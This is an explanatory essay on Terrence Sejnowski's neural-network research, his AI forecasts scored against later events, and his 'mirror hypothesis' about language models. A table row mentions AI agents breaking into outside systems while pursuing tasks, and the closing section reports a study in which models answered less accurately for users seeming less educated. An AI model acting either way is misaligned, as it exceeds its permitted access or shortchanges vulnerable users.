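# Terrence Sejnowski's AI forecasts and his claims about what language models understand

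## Who is Terrence Sejnowski, and what shaped his expectations of AI?

Terrence Sejnowski is a computational neuroscientist, which means he uses mathematics and computer models to study how brains work. He is a professor at the Salk Institute and the University of California San Diego, and president of the foundation that organises NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference. In the 1980s he helped invent some of the first methods for training neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all of today's AI. Since 2018 he has also written books and articles about where AI is heading and what language models understand. Much of what he expects of AI is based on what he saw succeed and fail early in his career.

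### Rules and learning

When Sejnowski started out, most AI researchers wrote rules by hand. To make a computer recognise a bird, a programmer would work out which features distinguish birds and write them into code. This worked poorly for vision. In a talk about his first book on AI, *The Deep Learning Revolution* (2018), Sejnowski showed two zebra finches in different poses. A program that compares pictures by overlaying them will match a finch to another species in the same pose before it matches the two finches. He also said that MIT gave the vision problem to undergraduates as a summer project in the 1960s, a story he had checked with Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI.

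A neural network instead consists of many simple units, each of which adds up the signals from other units and passes on a result. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. A learning algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights. It compares the network's output with examples and adjusts the weights slightly until the two match more closely.

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron did this in the 1950s with a single layer of weights. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such a network can only separate categories that a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) can divide, and they doubted that anyone would find a way to train networks with more layers. The difficulty was working out which of a network's many weights caused a wrong answer when it had "hidden" units between input and output. In *The Brains Behind Today's AI Revolution*,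 an interview with his university, UC San Diego, Sejnowski recalls that most people thought the problem had no solution.

### The Boltzmann machine

Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, offered one. Each unit in their network is either on (1) or off (0), and stands for a small hypothesis about the data. A positive weight between two units means that the hypotheses support each other, a negative weight that they conflict. Every overall pattern of ons and offs has an "energy":

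E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ θᵢsᵢ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, counted once per pair, and sᵢ is the state of unit i. The threshold θᵢ is a fixed amount added to the energy when unit i is on. Patterns that are consistent with the weights have low energy.

The units switch at random, with odds that favour low energy. A unit turns on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ΔE/T)), where ΔE is the energy saved by turning on and T works like a temperature. At T = 1, a unit turns on 73% of the time if doing so lowers the energy by 1, and 27% of the time if it raises the energy by 1. If every unit always took the lower-energy state, the network would get stuck in the first tolerable arrangement it reached. Occasional moves to higher energy let it escape poor solutions, as Hinton (2024) explained in his Nobel lecture.

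Learning has two phases. The experimenters first hold the visible units to an example, let the hidden units settle, and record how often each pair of units is on together. Then they release everything, let the network run with no input, and record the same thing again. Sejnowski calls this second phase the sleep state. The rule for changing each weight is:

Δwᵢⱼ = ε(pᵢⱼ − p′ᵢⱼ)

where p is how often the pair is on together with data, p′ is the same frequency without data, and ε is a small learning rate.

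Suppose two units are on together 60% of the time with data and 35% without, and the learning rate is 0.1. The weight changes by 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.35) = 0.025, so a weight of 0.500 becomes 0.525. The larger weight lowers the energy of patterns in which both units are on, and the pair will come on together a little more often the next time the network runs freely. If the figures were 20% with data and 45% without, the weight would fall to 0.475. Once the two frequencies match, the weight stops moving. (The 1985 simulations used a cruder version, with a fixed step up or down depending on the sign of the difference.)

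The rule adjusts each weight using only the behaviour of the two units it connects, even though the weight's best value depends on all the other weights. Hinton (2007), in *Boltzmann machine*, points out that the difference between the two frequencies contains all the information from the rest of the network needed to adjust the weight. Sejnowski found this biologically plausible, since a connection between two real neurons can also register only what those two neurons do. The need for a sleep phase further persuaded him that he and Hinton were on the right track.

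The tests were small. In one, four units had to pass a message to four others through two hidden units, so the network had to learn a code. It learned one in all 250 runs, with a median of 110 learning cycles, though one run took 1,810. With eight units on each side and three in the middle, it found all eight codes in 16 of 20 runs. Ackley and colleagues had shown that hidden units could learn, but they called the algorithm "very slow", and it wasn't yet a practical tool.

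### NETtalk

The practical tool was backpropagation, which calculates the error at the output and works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to it. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) used it to train networks on English pronunciation, which is full of exceptions. The "a" is long in "gave" and "brave", for example, but not in "have". DECtalk, a commercial system of the time, stored common and irregular words in a table and applied hand-written rules to the rest.

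NETtalk took in seven letters at a time and, without a table or rules, had to produce the speech sound for the middle one, with the three letters on each side as context. The text then moved along by one letter. Sejnowski has since described the network as having 200 units and 18,000 weights, which is a little imprecise. The standard version had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units, with 18,629 weights.

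Early in training, NETtalk produced one vowel for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants, so it babbled. After ten passes through its training text, a listener could understand it. On the 1,000 most common English words, a version with 120 hidden units got 98% of sounds right, against 82% for a network with no hidden units. On a 20,012-word dictionary, most of it new, the same version scored 77%, rising to 90% after five passes of further training. Memorising can't explain this, because the standard network's weights held about 80,000 bits and storing the dictionary would have taken nearly two million.

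These scores are for individual sounds. At 90% per sound, a six-sound word comes out entirely right only about half the time, if errors are independent. Sejnowski and Rosenberg chose the input and output codes themselves, but they gave the network no rules of English pronunciation, and it learned both the regularities and many of the exceptions.

### Temporal difference learning

NETtalk needed the correct answer for every letter during training. A program learning a board game often has only a win or a loss at the end to learn from. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, deals with cases like this. One of its central methods is temporal difference learning, which ACM, the computing society that gives the Turing Award, ranks among the most important contributions of Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton.

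The trick is to learn from changes in one's own predictions. At each step the program estimates the reward still to come, makes a move, and estimates again:

error = reward received + γ × new estimate − old estimate

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A program might estimate a 50% chance of winning, make a move, and then raise its estimate to 60%. No reward has arrived yet, so with γ at 1 the error is +0.10. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program raises its estimate for the earlier position to 51%. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the new estimate in this calculation, and over many games the results change the estimates for earlier and earlier positions, back to the opening moves.

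Gerald Tesauro of IBM applied temporal difference learning to backgammon. His program, TD-Gammon, began with random weights and learned by choosing the moves for both sides. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that a network with 40 hidden units, initially given only the positions of the checkers, reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games against itself. A later version lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Sejnowski has since described TD-Gammon as playing at a world-champion level, which slightly overstates its record. The strongest versions also used features that Tesauro had designed by hand.

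In the 1990s Peter Dayan and Read Montague, then postdoctoral researchers in Sejnowski's laboratory, saw that the same calculation might describe dopamine neurons. These cells seemed to signal the difference between the reward an animal received and the reward it expected. For Sejnowski, this linked an engineering method to a brain circuit, the basal ganglia, which sits beneath the cortex and helps select actions.

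AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, then seemed to settle the matter in 2017 by beating Ke Jie, the world's top player of the board game Go. In *Large Language models and the reverse turing test*, Sejnowski (2022) writes that AlphaGo used the same learning algorithms as TD-Gammon with a billion times more computing power. He thinks of AlphaGo as a model of the cortex joined to a model of the basal ganglia.

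### Three convictions

This work convinced Sejnowski that learning works better than rules. In his survey of the field, *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence* (2020), he argues that handcrafted programs worked only in tidy settings, such as a world of identically painted blocks under fixed lighting. He was more guarded in 1985, when he and his co-authors thought it was a mistake to suppose that a general learning rule would make rule-based models unnecessary. TD-Gammon's handmade features suggest they were partly right.

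He also expects networks to improve with size. *Massively Parallel Architectures for AI* (Fahlman, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1983) already contains the idea that intelligence needs enormous computing power. NETtalk got better with more hidden units, and Tesauro saw the same in his backgammon networks. These networks were small, though, and Sejnowski admits that no one in the 1980s knew how far the trend would continue. It continued well beyond them. By his figures, training the language model GPT-3 in 2020 took about a trillion times as much computing as training NETtalk.

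Sejnowski's most distinctive conviction is that AI should take designs from the brain. He likes to point out that brains are the only proof that problems such as vision can be solved. He answers the old objection that aircraft don't flap their wings by noting that the Wright brothers watched gliding birds closely. The approach has had successes, including image-recognition networks modelled on the visual cortex, but his own history also contains a counterexample. The Boltzmann machine was more brain-like than backpropagation, which overtook it because it was much more efficient. A problem that brains solve may therefore have other solutions that don't need the same parts. This matters because several of his expectations, including a seven-part list of improvements for language models, start from something that brains have and the models lack.

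### How a language model works

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict missing or next words in a huge body of text. During training, the algorithm hides a word, the network assigns a probability to each candidate, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the real word becomes more likely. The text supplies the answers, so nobody has to label anything. Grammar, facts and style all help with prediction, and the weights come to reflect them. Sejnowski reprints an example from the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, "A wing is for producing ___", which is hard to complete reliably without having picked up something about flight.

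The model writes by predicting the next word, adding it to the text, and repeating. GPT-3 did this with 175 billion weights, about nine million times as many as NETtalk.

Users steer a trained model with a prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Sejnowski calls this priming when the prompt sets up a dialogue with instructions or examples. One worked example can be enough for a model to solve similar word problems step by step. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect ends with the conversation.

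Fine-tuning does change the weights. Developers train the model further for a particular task or manner of answering, as Google did to make its LaMDA model safer and more accurate. At this stage, people also judge the model's answers, and their judgements serve as a reward that trains it to give answers they prefer. Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025) describes this as a key method for training language models. Reinforcement learning also underlies the newer "reasoning" models, according to The Decoder's *Algorithms from the 1980s power today's AI breakthroughs, earn Turing Award*.

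### What he has put on record

Sejnowski set out his expectations in four main works:

- **October 2018:** *The Deep Learning Revolution*, a book on how neural networks took over AI and what would follow.
- **January 2020:** "The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence", a journal article.
- **July 2022:** "Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test", a preprint that reached a journal in February 2023. It contains his proposal that a model's apparent intelligence mirrors that of the person questioning it.
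- **October 2024:** *ChatGPT and the Future of AI*, a book.

Sejnowski's expectations of AI mix quite different kinds of statements, including forecasts with dates. In 2022 he wrote that "in a decade or so" personal assistants built on language models would leapfrog Siri and Alexa. That sets a deadline of around 2032, though the forecast could come true earlier. In 2018 he said that self-driving cars would appear within a couple of years, a deadline that passed long ago.

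The publisher's summary of *The Deep Learning Revolution* (2018) says that "someday" a driverless car will drive with more skill than its owner, and the 2020 article predicts that keyboards will join typewriters in museums. Neither gives a date, so by December 2026 these predictions may have come true, or the world may have moved towards or away from them, but they can't strictly have failed. The 2022 prediction that the "next generation" of language models would have the equivalent of a hippocampus, the brain structure that forms new lasting memories, is harder to classify. "Next generation" sounds like a date, but nobody agrees on when one generation of models ends.

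Sejnowski's claims about what language models can do at present should be judged against the models that existed when he made them. When he wrote in 2022 that language models could not store new experiences in long-term memory during a dialogue, he was describing systems such as GPT-3 and LaMDA. If a later model can do this, his claim is out of date, but that doesn't mean it was wrong in 2022.

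## Which of his forecasts about what AI would do have held up?

### Driverless vehicles

Sejnowski's most specific forecast is a timetable for self-driving vehicles. In *Why data is the new oil*, an article adapted from *The Deep Learning Revolution*, Sejnowski (2018) expected trucks to become autonomous first, "probably in 10 years". He gave taxis 15 years and private cars 15 to 25, "from start to finish". Counted from 2018, that means 2028 for trucks, 2033 for taxis and 2033 to 2043 for private cars.

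The phrase "from start to finish" makes the last date unclear. He may mean that private cars start to drive themselves in 2033 and the changeover ends in 2043, or that the whole process takes 15 to 25 years from a starting point he doesn't give. If it started when Google began work on driverless cars, around 2009, it would finish between 2024 and 2034. He also doesn't define "autonomous", which could mean the first vehicles in paid service or most of the vehicles on the road. He probably meant something closer to the second, because just before giving the timetable he was discussing a world in which self-driving cars are everywhere.

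He gave a much longer horizon in October 2018, the month the book came out. In The Verge's *A pioneering scientist explains ‘deep learning’*, he said that self-driving cars probably wouldn't be ubiquitous in ten years and that it "may take 50", or until 2068. He compared them to the laser, which filled a room when it was new and took 50 years to become a five-dollar pointer. He also said that year that self-driving cars would appear within a couple of years, so he had given three horizons. They are compatible if the shortest refers to the first cars and the longest to cars everywhere, but then almost any outcome before 2068 would fit one of them.

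Of the technologies he made forecasts about, self-driving taxis have come furthest. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, so his forecast of a couple of years roughly came true. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put the company's fleet at 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, with a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026) says the company now operates in 15 US cities. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, took that figure from the state regulator's data and found a rise of 50% in a year.

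The cars still need some human help. Waymo's remote staff assisted stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. The cars drove nearly 48% of their miles without a passenger. Hubbard also found that reported collisions fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable data. The regulator counts any contact as a collision, however minor.

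Sejnowski had the order wrong: driverless taxis reached paying customers more than four years before driverless trucks did. Aurora, an American company, began its first driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, and within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. Taxis probably came first partly because a taxi company can choose its streets. Waymo could start in a few well-mapped districts at city speeds, whereas long-haul trucks need freeways, which Waymo stopped using for more than two months in 2026.

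His dates are harder to score because they depend on what counts as autonomous. If the first driverless service is enough, trucks arrived about three years earlier than he forecast and taxis about 13 years earlier. If driverless vehicles have to be the norm, neither has arrived, but neither deadline has passed. Private cars are further behind, since the driving systems sold to ordinary owners have mostly required someone to watch the road, and cars that never need a driver are far from common. On the simplest reading, his window for those cars opens in 2033, so that forecast can't be scored yet.

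### Drivers, students and robots

Sejnowski also wrote that self-driving cars would "soon" disrupt the livelihoods of millions of truck and taxi drivers. He was wrong, because it hasn't happened after eight years. A fleet of 4,000 self-driving taxis is too small to have done this, even if drivers in San Francisco or Phoenix have lost some fares.

Sejnowski did better with his forecast that high-school students would soon be able to build AI applications. A student can now describe an app in plain English and have a language model write the code, or connect a program to a model someone else has trained. In 2018 he expected this to come from cheaper computing and more automated software. Both helped, but it mattered more that students no longer had to train their own network.

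Robots have lagged behind software, as Sejnowski expected. He told The Verge that a body is harder to reproduce than a brain. Two years later, in an interview with a Chinese business school (Chen, 2020, *The Future of Machine Learning*), he said that nobody was anywhere near building something with the dexterity of a hand. He guessed that it would take "maybe" another 40 years, apparently referring to robots with bodies and abilities like ours.

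The gap was still there in late 2026, when language models were settling famous open problems in mathematics but robots that could do ordinary household chores were rare. Carmakers have tried humanoid robots for simple handling jobs on factory lines, so "nowhere near" may now be too strong for some kinds of work. But those jobs require far less than the general skill of a human hand.

### Will AI replace workers or make them smarter?

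Sejnowski's view on jobs has hardly changed. In AWS's *Terry Sejnowski on the AI Revolution*, an interview about his 2018 book, he said that AI wouldn't replace humans and would "make us smarter". In CXOTalk's *AI, Deep Learning, and the Future of Work* in 2024, he said that "in the short run, you're not going to lose your job", though the job would change and workers would have to keep learning new skills.

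His favourite evidence comes from games. Chess programs overtook the best players, people kept playing, and the standard of human play rose. Magnus Carlsen, who grew up in a small Norwegian town, could practise against a program instead of moving to a city full of grandmasters. Sejnowski also likes a medical example where doctors and an AI system each classified about 90% of skin lesions correctly, and doctors using the system reached 98%. He says they did better together because the system had seen more of the rare conditions and the doctors knew the common ones more deeply.

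These examples show what happens when people keep their jobs, but whether they will keep them is the question in dispute. Chess fans want to watch people play, but a company with 10,000 customer emails to answer has no similar preference for people. The medical gain also depends on the doctor and the AI system each knowing something the other doesn't. If the AI system catches up on the common conditions too, the doctor has less to add.

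Employment data partly support him. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen in the American jobs most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of more experienced workers in the same jobs showed no such fall. Economists still dispute how much of the drop AI caused.

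On this evidence, his forecast has held up better for experienced workers than for people starting their careers. His 2024 sentence can be literally true and still leave out the group with the most reason to worry, because someone who never gets hired hasn't lost a job. Employment figures don't measure whether AI has made workers smarter.

### Seven missing pieces

Sejnowski's 2022 paper on language models lists seven things the models lacked. His goal was what he calls artificial general autonomy, meaning an AI that can keep itself going and pursue goals in the real world. He separates this from general intelligence because most of what a brain does, such as regulating energy, sleep and the body's response to stress, has little to do with talking or reasoning. An animal that failed at these tasks would die however clever it was. For most of the seven gaps, he pointed to something in brains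 or bodies that developers could copy.

| Missing in 2022 | What he wanted to borrow from nature | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Reward learning, as in the basal ganglia, and the systems that keep a body stable | Partly there. Developers train models with rewards, and agents pursue long tasks, sometimes to the point of breaking into outside systems. People usually set the tasks. |
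| Long-term memory | An equivalent of the hippocampus, for lifelong learning | Partly there. Assistants keep notes about users, but a conversation doesn't normally change the model's weights. |
| Continuity in long dialogues | Units and weights that change over a range of time scales, as synapses do | Largely there. Some models can take in hundreds of times more text at once than GPT-3 could. |
| Sensory experience | Direct links between words and the senses | Largely there for sight and sound. Models accept images, audio and video. |
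| A body | Distributed control of many joints and muscles | At an early stage. Language models can control robots, with mixed results. |
| Independence from curated data and programmers | Brain systems for surviving in uncertain surroundings | Partly there. AI writes much of the code and some of the training data, and people still direct the work. |
| A longer "childhood" | Slow development in stages, with a long period of easy learning | Not adopted. Developers train models in stages, but nothing in the process resembles years of growing up among people. |

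Whether the forecast in the sixth row has held up depends on what counts as independence. Language models now do much of the work programmers used to do, but Sejnowski meant something more like an animal finding its own way through an unfamiliar place.

Memory needs the most care, because the word can mean either saved text or a change in the model's weights. Suppose a user tells an assistant that she is allergic to nuts. The software saves this as a line of text and adds it to the prompt when she asks for a recipe the next week, so the model avoids nuts. If she deletes the line, no trace of the allergy is left, because the model's weights never changed.

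Continual learning means that a model keeps changing with experience after its main training. A year of tennis practice improves a player in ways that reading notes could not. Similarly, a model that learned continually could get better at a company's work by doing it, without anyone writing the lessons down. But new learning tends to damage old learning. Sejnowski told CXOTalk that fine-tuning a model on extra data leaves it somewhat "dumbed down" because of the added burden.

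In 2022 he compared language models to people who have lost the hippocampus and can't form new long-term memories. Models can now use stored notes, much as such a patient might use a notebook. This has removed the "Hello, world!" problem he complained about, in which a model had to start afresh with each person. But he predicted that the next generation of models would have continual lifelong learning. Several generations later, the leading assistants still mostly gain lasting new skills when developers train and release a new version.

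In the 2024 interview he added another missing piece, "system two". Psychologists use this term for slow, deliberate thinking, and Sejnowski used it for thinking that a model generates by itself. He said it wouldn't arrive in five or ten years and was "probably decades out". But earlier in the interview he had said that the next generation would have self-generated activity. He had also described how training by reward taught models to break problems into steps, which raised their scores on some math problems from 20% to 80%.

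Sejnowski seems to have used "system two" to mean something like what people do when nobody is talking to them, such as planning or going over the past. Assistants generally still wait for a prompt or a scheduled task, so his forecast could still turn out to be right in that sense. If system two means deliberate reasoning, the forecast was out of date almost as soon as he made it, since models now routinely work through long chains of reasoning before they answer.

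### Leapfrogging Siri and Alexa

Sejnowski forecast in 2022 that language-model assistants would leapfrog Siri and Alexa in about a decade. He was right about the direction but overestimated the wait by most of a decade. OpenAI released ChatGPT four months after his preprint came out, and within a year or two such assistants could draft, explain, translate and plan far better than Siri or Alexa. In 2025 Amazon began replacing the original Alexa with a version that uses language models. At its developer conference in October 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users.

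His own account of how technology spreads would have suggested an earlier date. He told Chen that new technologies take decades to go from a first demonstration to wide use because they need infrastructure, as cars needed paved roads. He said AI had grown unusually fast because cloud computing was already in place and phones could connect to it. A language-model assistant needed little else. Robots and driverless taxis need factories, depots, permits and extensive testing on real streets, and have spread much more slowly.

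### Did these gains come from copying the brain?

Sejnowski expected AI to improve by borrowing more parts from the brain, but most of the progress on his list did not require building a hippocampus or synapses with several time scales. Developers added memory through ordinary software engineering, by saving notes as text and inserting them into prompts. Models keep track of long dialogues mainly because developers increased the amount of text they can process at once. They handle pictures by converting them into the same kind of numerical input as words.

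Much of the remaining progress came from larger networks. In Chen's 2020 interview, Sejnowski said that the largest networks had hundreds of millions of weights and that the brain was ahead by a factor of about a million. In 2024, he told CXOTalk that networks had reached a trillion weights, or 1% of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. These figures show how quickly the gap in size, which money could close, had narrowed. They don't measure ability, because a weight is much simpler than a synapse.

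His forecast about giving models goals has held up best. In 2022 he proposed adding reward learning to the loop between a model's outputs and its inputs, and developers now train reasoning models by rewarding the final answers they reach after writing out a long chain of reasoning. This is recognisably his idea, though the details differ from the brain mechanism he had in mind. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model (2025) without the running estimate of future reward that temporal difference learning uses. Instead, it had the model write a group of answers to each problem and rewarded those that scored above the group's average.

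In *Are brains and AI converging?*, an excerpt from his 2024 book, Sejnowski argues that neuroscience and AI both study huge numbers of simple, densely connected units that learn from experience. He traces temporal difference learning to experiments on reward in animals. He also likens the word-by-word loop of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to the signals that loop between the cortex and the basal ganglia when a person speaks or acts. Brains and language models may both build knowledge of the world from many small predictions.

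The transformer's likeness to the brain is interesting, but Sejnowski noticed it after engineers had built the transformer for other reasons. His 2022 paper lists some of the transformer's advantages: it processes a whole sentence at once, it can connect words that are far apart, and it runs efficiently on parallel hardware. A resemblance found afterwards could mean that engineers independently arrived at a good solution that brains also use, but it isn't evidence that anyone copied the brain.

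Others in neuroscience see the fields moving apart. Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra, writes in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) that the machinery behind AI's recent achievements owes neuroscience "surprisingly little." His citation analysis gives Sejnowski some support, since it found a real and growing connection between the fields. But the connection is narrow, with AI mostly supplying neuroscience with tools, and much of what neuroscience supplies to AI consisting of classical concepts. David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, also describes the fields as diverging in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026).

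Much of this disagreement is about what "converging" means. Sejnowski is clearly right if it means that neuroscientists increasingly rely on AI, and he gives good examples, such as software that traces the wiring of neural circuits in microscope images. But Duarte has the stronger argument if it means that the newest AI systems work more and more like brains.

Sejnowski wants to train a "large neurofoundation model" on recordings of brain activity together with video, sound and eye movements, by hiding parts of the data and having the model fill them in. Scientists could then run experiments on the model instead of on an animal. He cites work by Gerald Pao at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, who recorded almost all of the roughly 100,000 neurons in flies and zebrafish larvae while tracking their behaviour. Pao's models simulated flies walking and larvae escaping from water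 low in oxygen, and observers couldn't tell the simulations from real behaviour. Modelling only the neurons or only the behaviour wasn't enough to achieve this.

Sejnowski calls this proof that brain activity and behaviour can be "downloaded". The result is strong, but it covers only two simple behaviours in two very small brains and is far from the "immortal generative version" of a person that he imagines. A model might also predict a neuron's activity perfectly without showing why it occurs. Neuroscientists are divided over whether models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026).

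AI researchers could still learn a good deal from the brain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) suggests that the brain's variety of cells and complex networks could show how to improve AI. Continual learning is one obvious area for improvement, and energy use is another, since a brain runs on about 20 watts. Sejnowski told CXOTalk that neuromorphic chips, which imitate the way neurons process signals, would probably make AI hardware 100 times more efficient, and possibly 1,000 times, over the next ten years, or by about 2034.

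## Does a language model understand, or does it reflect the person questioning it?

In 2022, three people published conversations with language models and drew incompatible conclusions about what they had been talking to. In his paper on the reverse Turing test, Sejnowski proposed that they might have disagreed because the models reflected the people questioning them.

### Three interviews

Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Google's LaMDA a story about three children in a kindergarten playground. Lucy gives Mateo a dandelion, with a quick glance at Ramesh. Mateo squashes it in his fist, and Ramesh looks grimly satisfied. Agüera y Arcas asked why Ramesh might be pleased if he had tried to play with Lucy earlier. LaMDA suggested that Lucy was learning that Mateo might not always be a good playmate. To reach this answer, a person would have to consider what Ramesh thought Lucy had learned about Mateo.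 Agüera y Arcas called this "high order social modelling".

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 questions that made no sense. GPT-3 answered that the world record for walking across the English Channel was 18 hours and 33 minutes, and that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. It also gave October 2016 as the date when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless" because GPT-3 seemed unaware that it was clueless.

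Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, asked LaMDA about itself and concluded that it was sentient. It told him that it was a person, knew that it existed, and sometimes felt happy or sad. But Lemoine had first told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, a 2024 paper on whether language models can be conscious, argues that this kind of prompt forces a model to imitate a conscious person. LaMDA had also spoken as Mount Everest when given a different opening prompt.

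### The nonsense test

Sejnowski asked GPT-3 two of Hofstadter's questions again. His prompt first described the model as a highly intelligent question-answering bot. GPT-3 still gave a record for walking across the Channel, this time 10 hours and 33 minutes, and now dated the bridge's second trip across Egypt to 1978. Sejnowski then added an instruction to reply "Nonsense" to nonsensical questions. GPT-3 did so for both, and still correctly placed the 1992 Olympics in Barcelona.

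Accounts of this test differ on the Channel crossing time. The Salk Institute's press release *AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent* (2023) gives 18 hours and 33 minutes as the answer Sejnowski received. Sejnowski's slides, *Brains and AI*, attribute that figure to Hofstadter and Bender and list 10 hours and 33 minutes as the result of his own test.

Sejnowski's result weakens Hofstadter's argument. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and questions in most text are followed by answers. A student may likewise invent an answer to a baffling exam question. So GPT-3's bad answers don't prove that it couldn't detect a problem with the questions.

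*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar test in which GPT-3 had to reply "yo be real" to nonsense questions. The author tossed a coin to decide whether each question would be real or nonsense, and GPT-3 reliably told the two kinds apart.

One commenter objected that the instruction makes the task much easier. Suppose that GPT-3 starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance that a question is nonsense, since people rarely ask such questions. The rule for updating on evidence is:

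new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

For GPT-3 to assign an 80% probability (odds of 4 to 1) that a question is nonsense, it would need evidence about 40,000 times as likely to appear in a nonsense question as in a sensible one. If the instruction raises the starting probability of nonsense to 1 in 3, the evidence only has to be 8 times as likely. A crude clue, such as the rare combination of "transported" and "Egypt", might then be enough, even if GPT-3 had no grasp of how large a bridge is.

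Other commenters found that GPT-3 also rejected sensible questions, answering "yo be real" when someone asked who President Warren Harding's great-grandparents were. It seemed to be treating questions it couldn't answer as nonsense, although another commenter got better answers by having the program generate 20 candidates and choose among them. Even the Channel question isn't pure nonsense, because a Sudanese refugee walked nearly all the way through the tunnel in 2015.

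Sejnowski showed that one sentence could greatly change GPT-3's answers. But he used only two nonsense questions, so he couldn't show how well GPT-3 recognised nonsense in general, or whether it did so by understanding the questions.

### The mirror hypothesis

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge talks to a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Sejnowski thought something like the opposite might be happening in the three interviews, because a model that adjusts its answers to suit the intelligence of the questions reveals something about the person asking. He called this a Reverse Turing Test, and the idea behind it the mirror hypothesis.

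Sejnowski has made different claims about how language models mirror their users. In *La Jolla Scientist Calls Chatbot Behavior ‘Terra Incognita’* (2023), he told Kastner that a network learns from people with many different personas and "has to adopt one of them in order to respond". When he talked to ChatGPT, it seemed to him that another neuroscientist was answering. This is the fairly weak claim that prompts affect which character a model plays and how good its answers are. In his slides, he makes the much stronger claim that "LLMs mirror the intelligence of the interviewer." If so, the intelligence that people see in a model comes from the person asking the questions.

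The three interviews are poor evidence for the strong version. Sejnowski chose them because their results conflicted, and they involved two different models, very different subjects and different prompts. LaMDA might have done better than GPT-3 because Google had trained it for dialogue, or because a story about children is easier to continue sensibly than a question about a travelling bridge. Nobody had rated the intelligence of the interviewers or the models. Sejnowski is also editor-in-chief of *Neural Computation*, which published the paper, so confirmation from elsewhere would be useful.

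Hofstadter is also an awkward example for Sejnowski, because he is a distinguished scientist and he got the silliest answers. Sejnowski can reply, correctly, that Hofstadter asked silly questions on purpose, but then the model is responding to the questions rather than to the intelligence of the person who wrote them.

Sejnowski proposed a proper test in which human raters would score the intelligence of the questioner and of the model in each interview. If he was right, the two scores would be highly correlated. He has tried this informally. In *Terry Sejnowski*, a podcast interview about his 2024 book, he told Kawasaki that he had asked people to rate four interviews and had found a striking match between the intelligence of the questions and of the answers. He gave no scores. Four interviews are very few, since two unrelated rankings of four items have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly.

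Even a large study of this kind would leave the main question open. A physics teacher gives a graduate student a more advanced answer than she gives a ten-year-old, so the scores would be correlated even though the teacher's knowledge of physics doesn't come from the student. Raters who had just read a clever question might also score the answer higher. A more informative study would keep the question the same and change who seems to be asking it, or give identical prompts to a weak model and a strong one.

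### How much do prompts matter?

Several later studies used similar designs, and they support the weak version. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) found that judges did no better than chance at telling three suitably prompted AI systems from people. Their 2025 preprint shows how much the prompt mattered. When they told GPT-4.5 to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, compared with 36% under a more basic prompt.

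The judges didn't write or see either prompt. GPT-4.5 seemed more human because the researchers had given it a better persona, not because cleverer people were questioning it. This supports Sejnowski's view that models adopt personas, but it doesn't show that the persona has to resemble the person questioning the model.

Personas have less effect on what a model knows. In *Playing Pretend* (2025), researchers at the Wharton School gave six models difficult multiple-choice questions and told them to answer as various characters. Expert personas generally didn't improve accuracy, and personas of a layperson or a small child often reduced it. A prompt can apparently make a model perform below its ability, but can't easily raise that ability.

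A model's answers can also depend on who appears to be asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) asked three models the same factual questions with different short descriptions of the user. The models tended to answer less accurately when the description suggested little education or weak English. This is the best support for the view that a model reflects its questioner, because the questions themselves hadn't changed. It is also a fault, since the correct answer to a factual question doesn't depend on the user's education or English.

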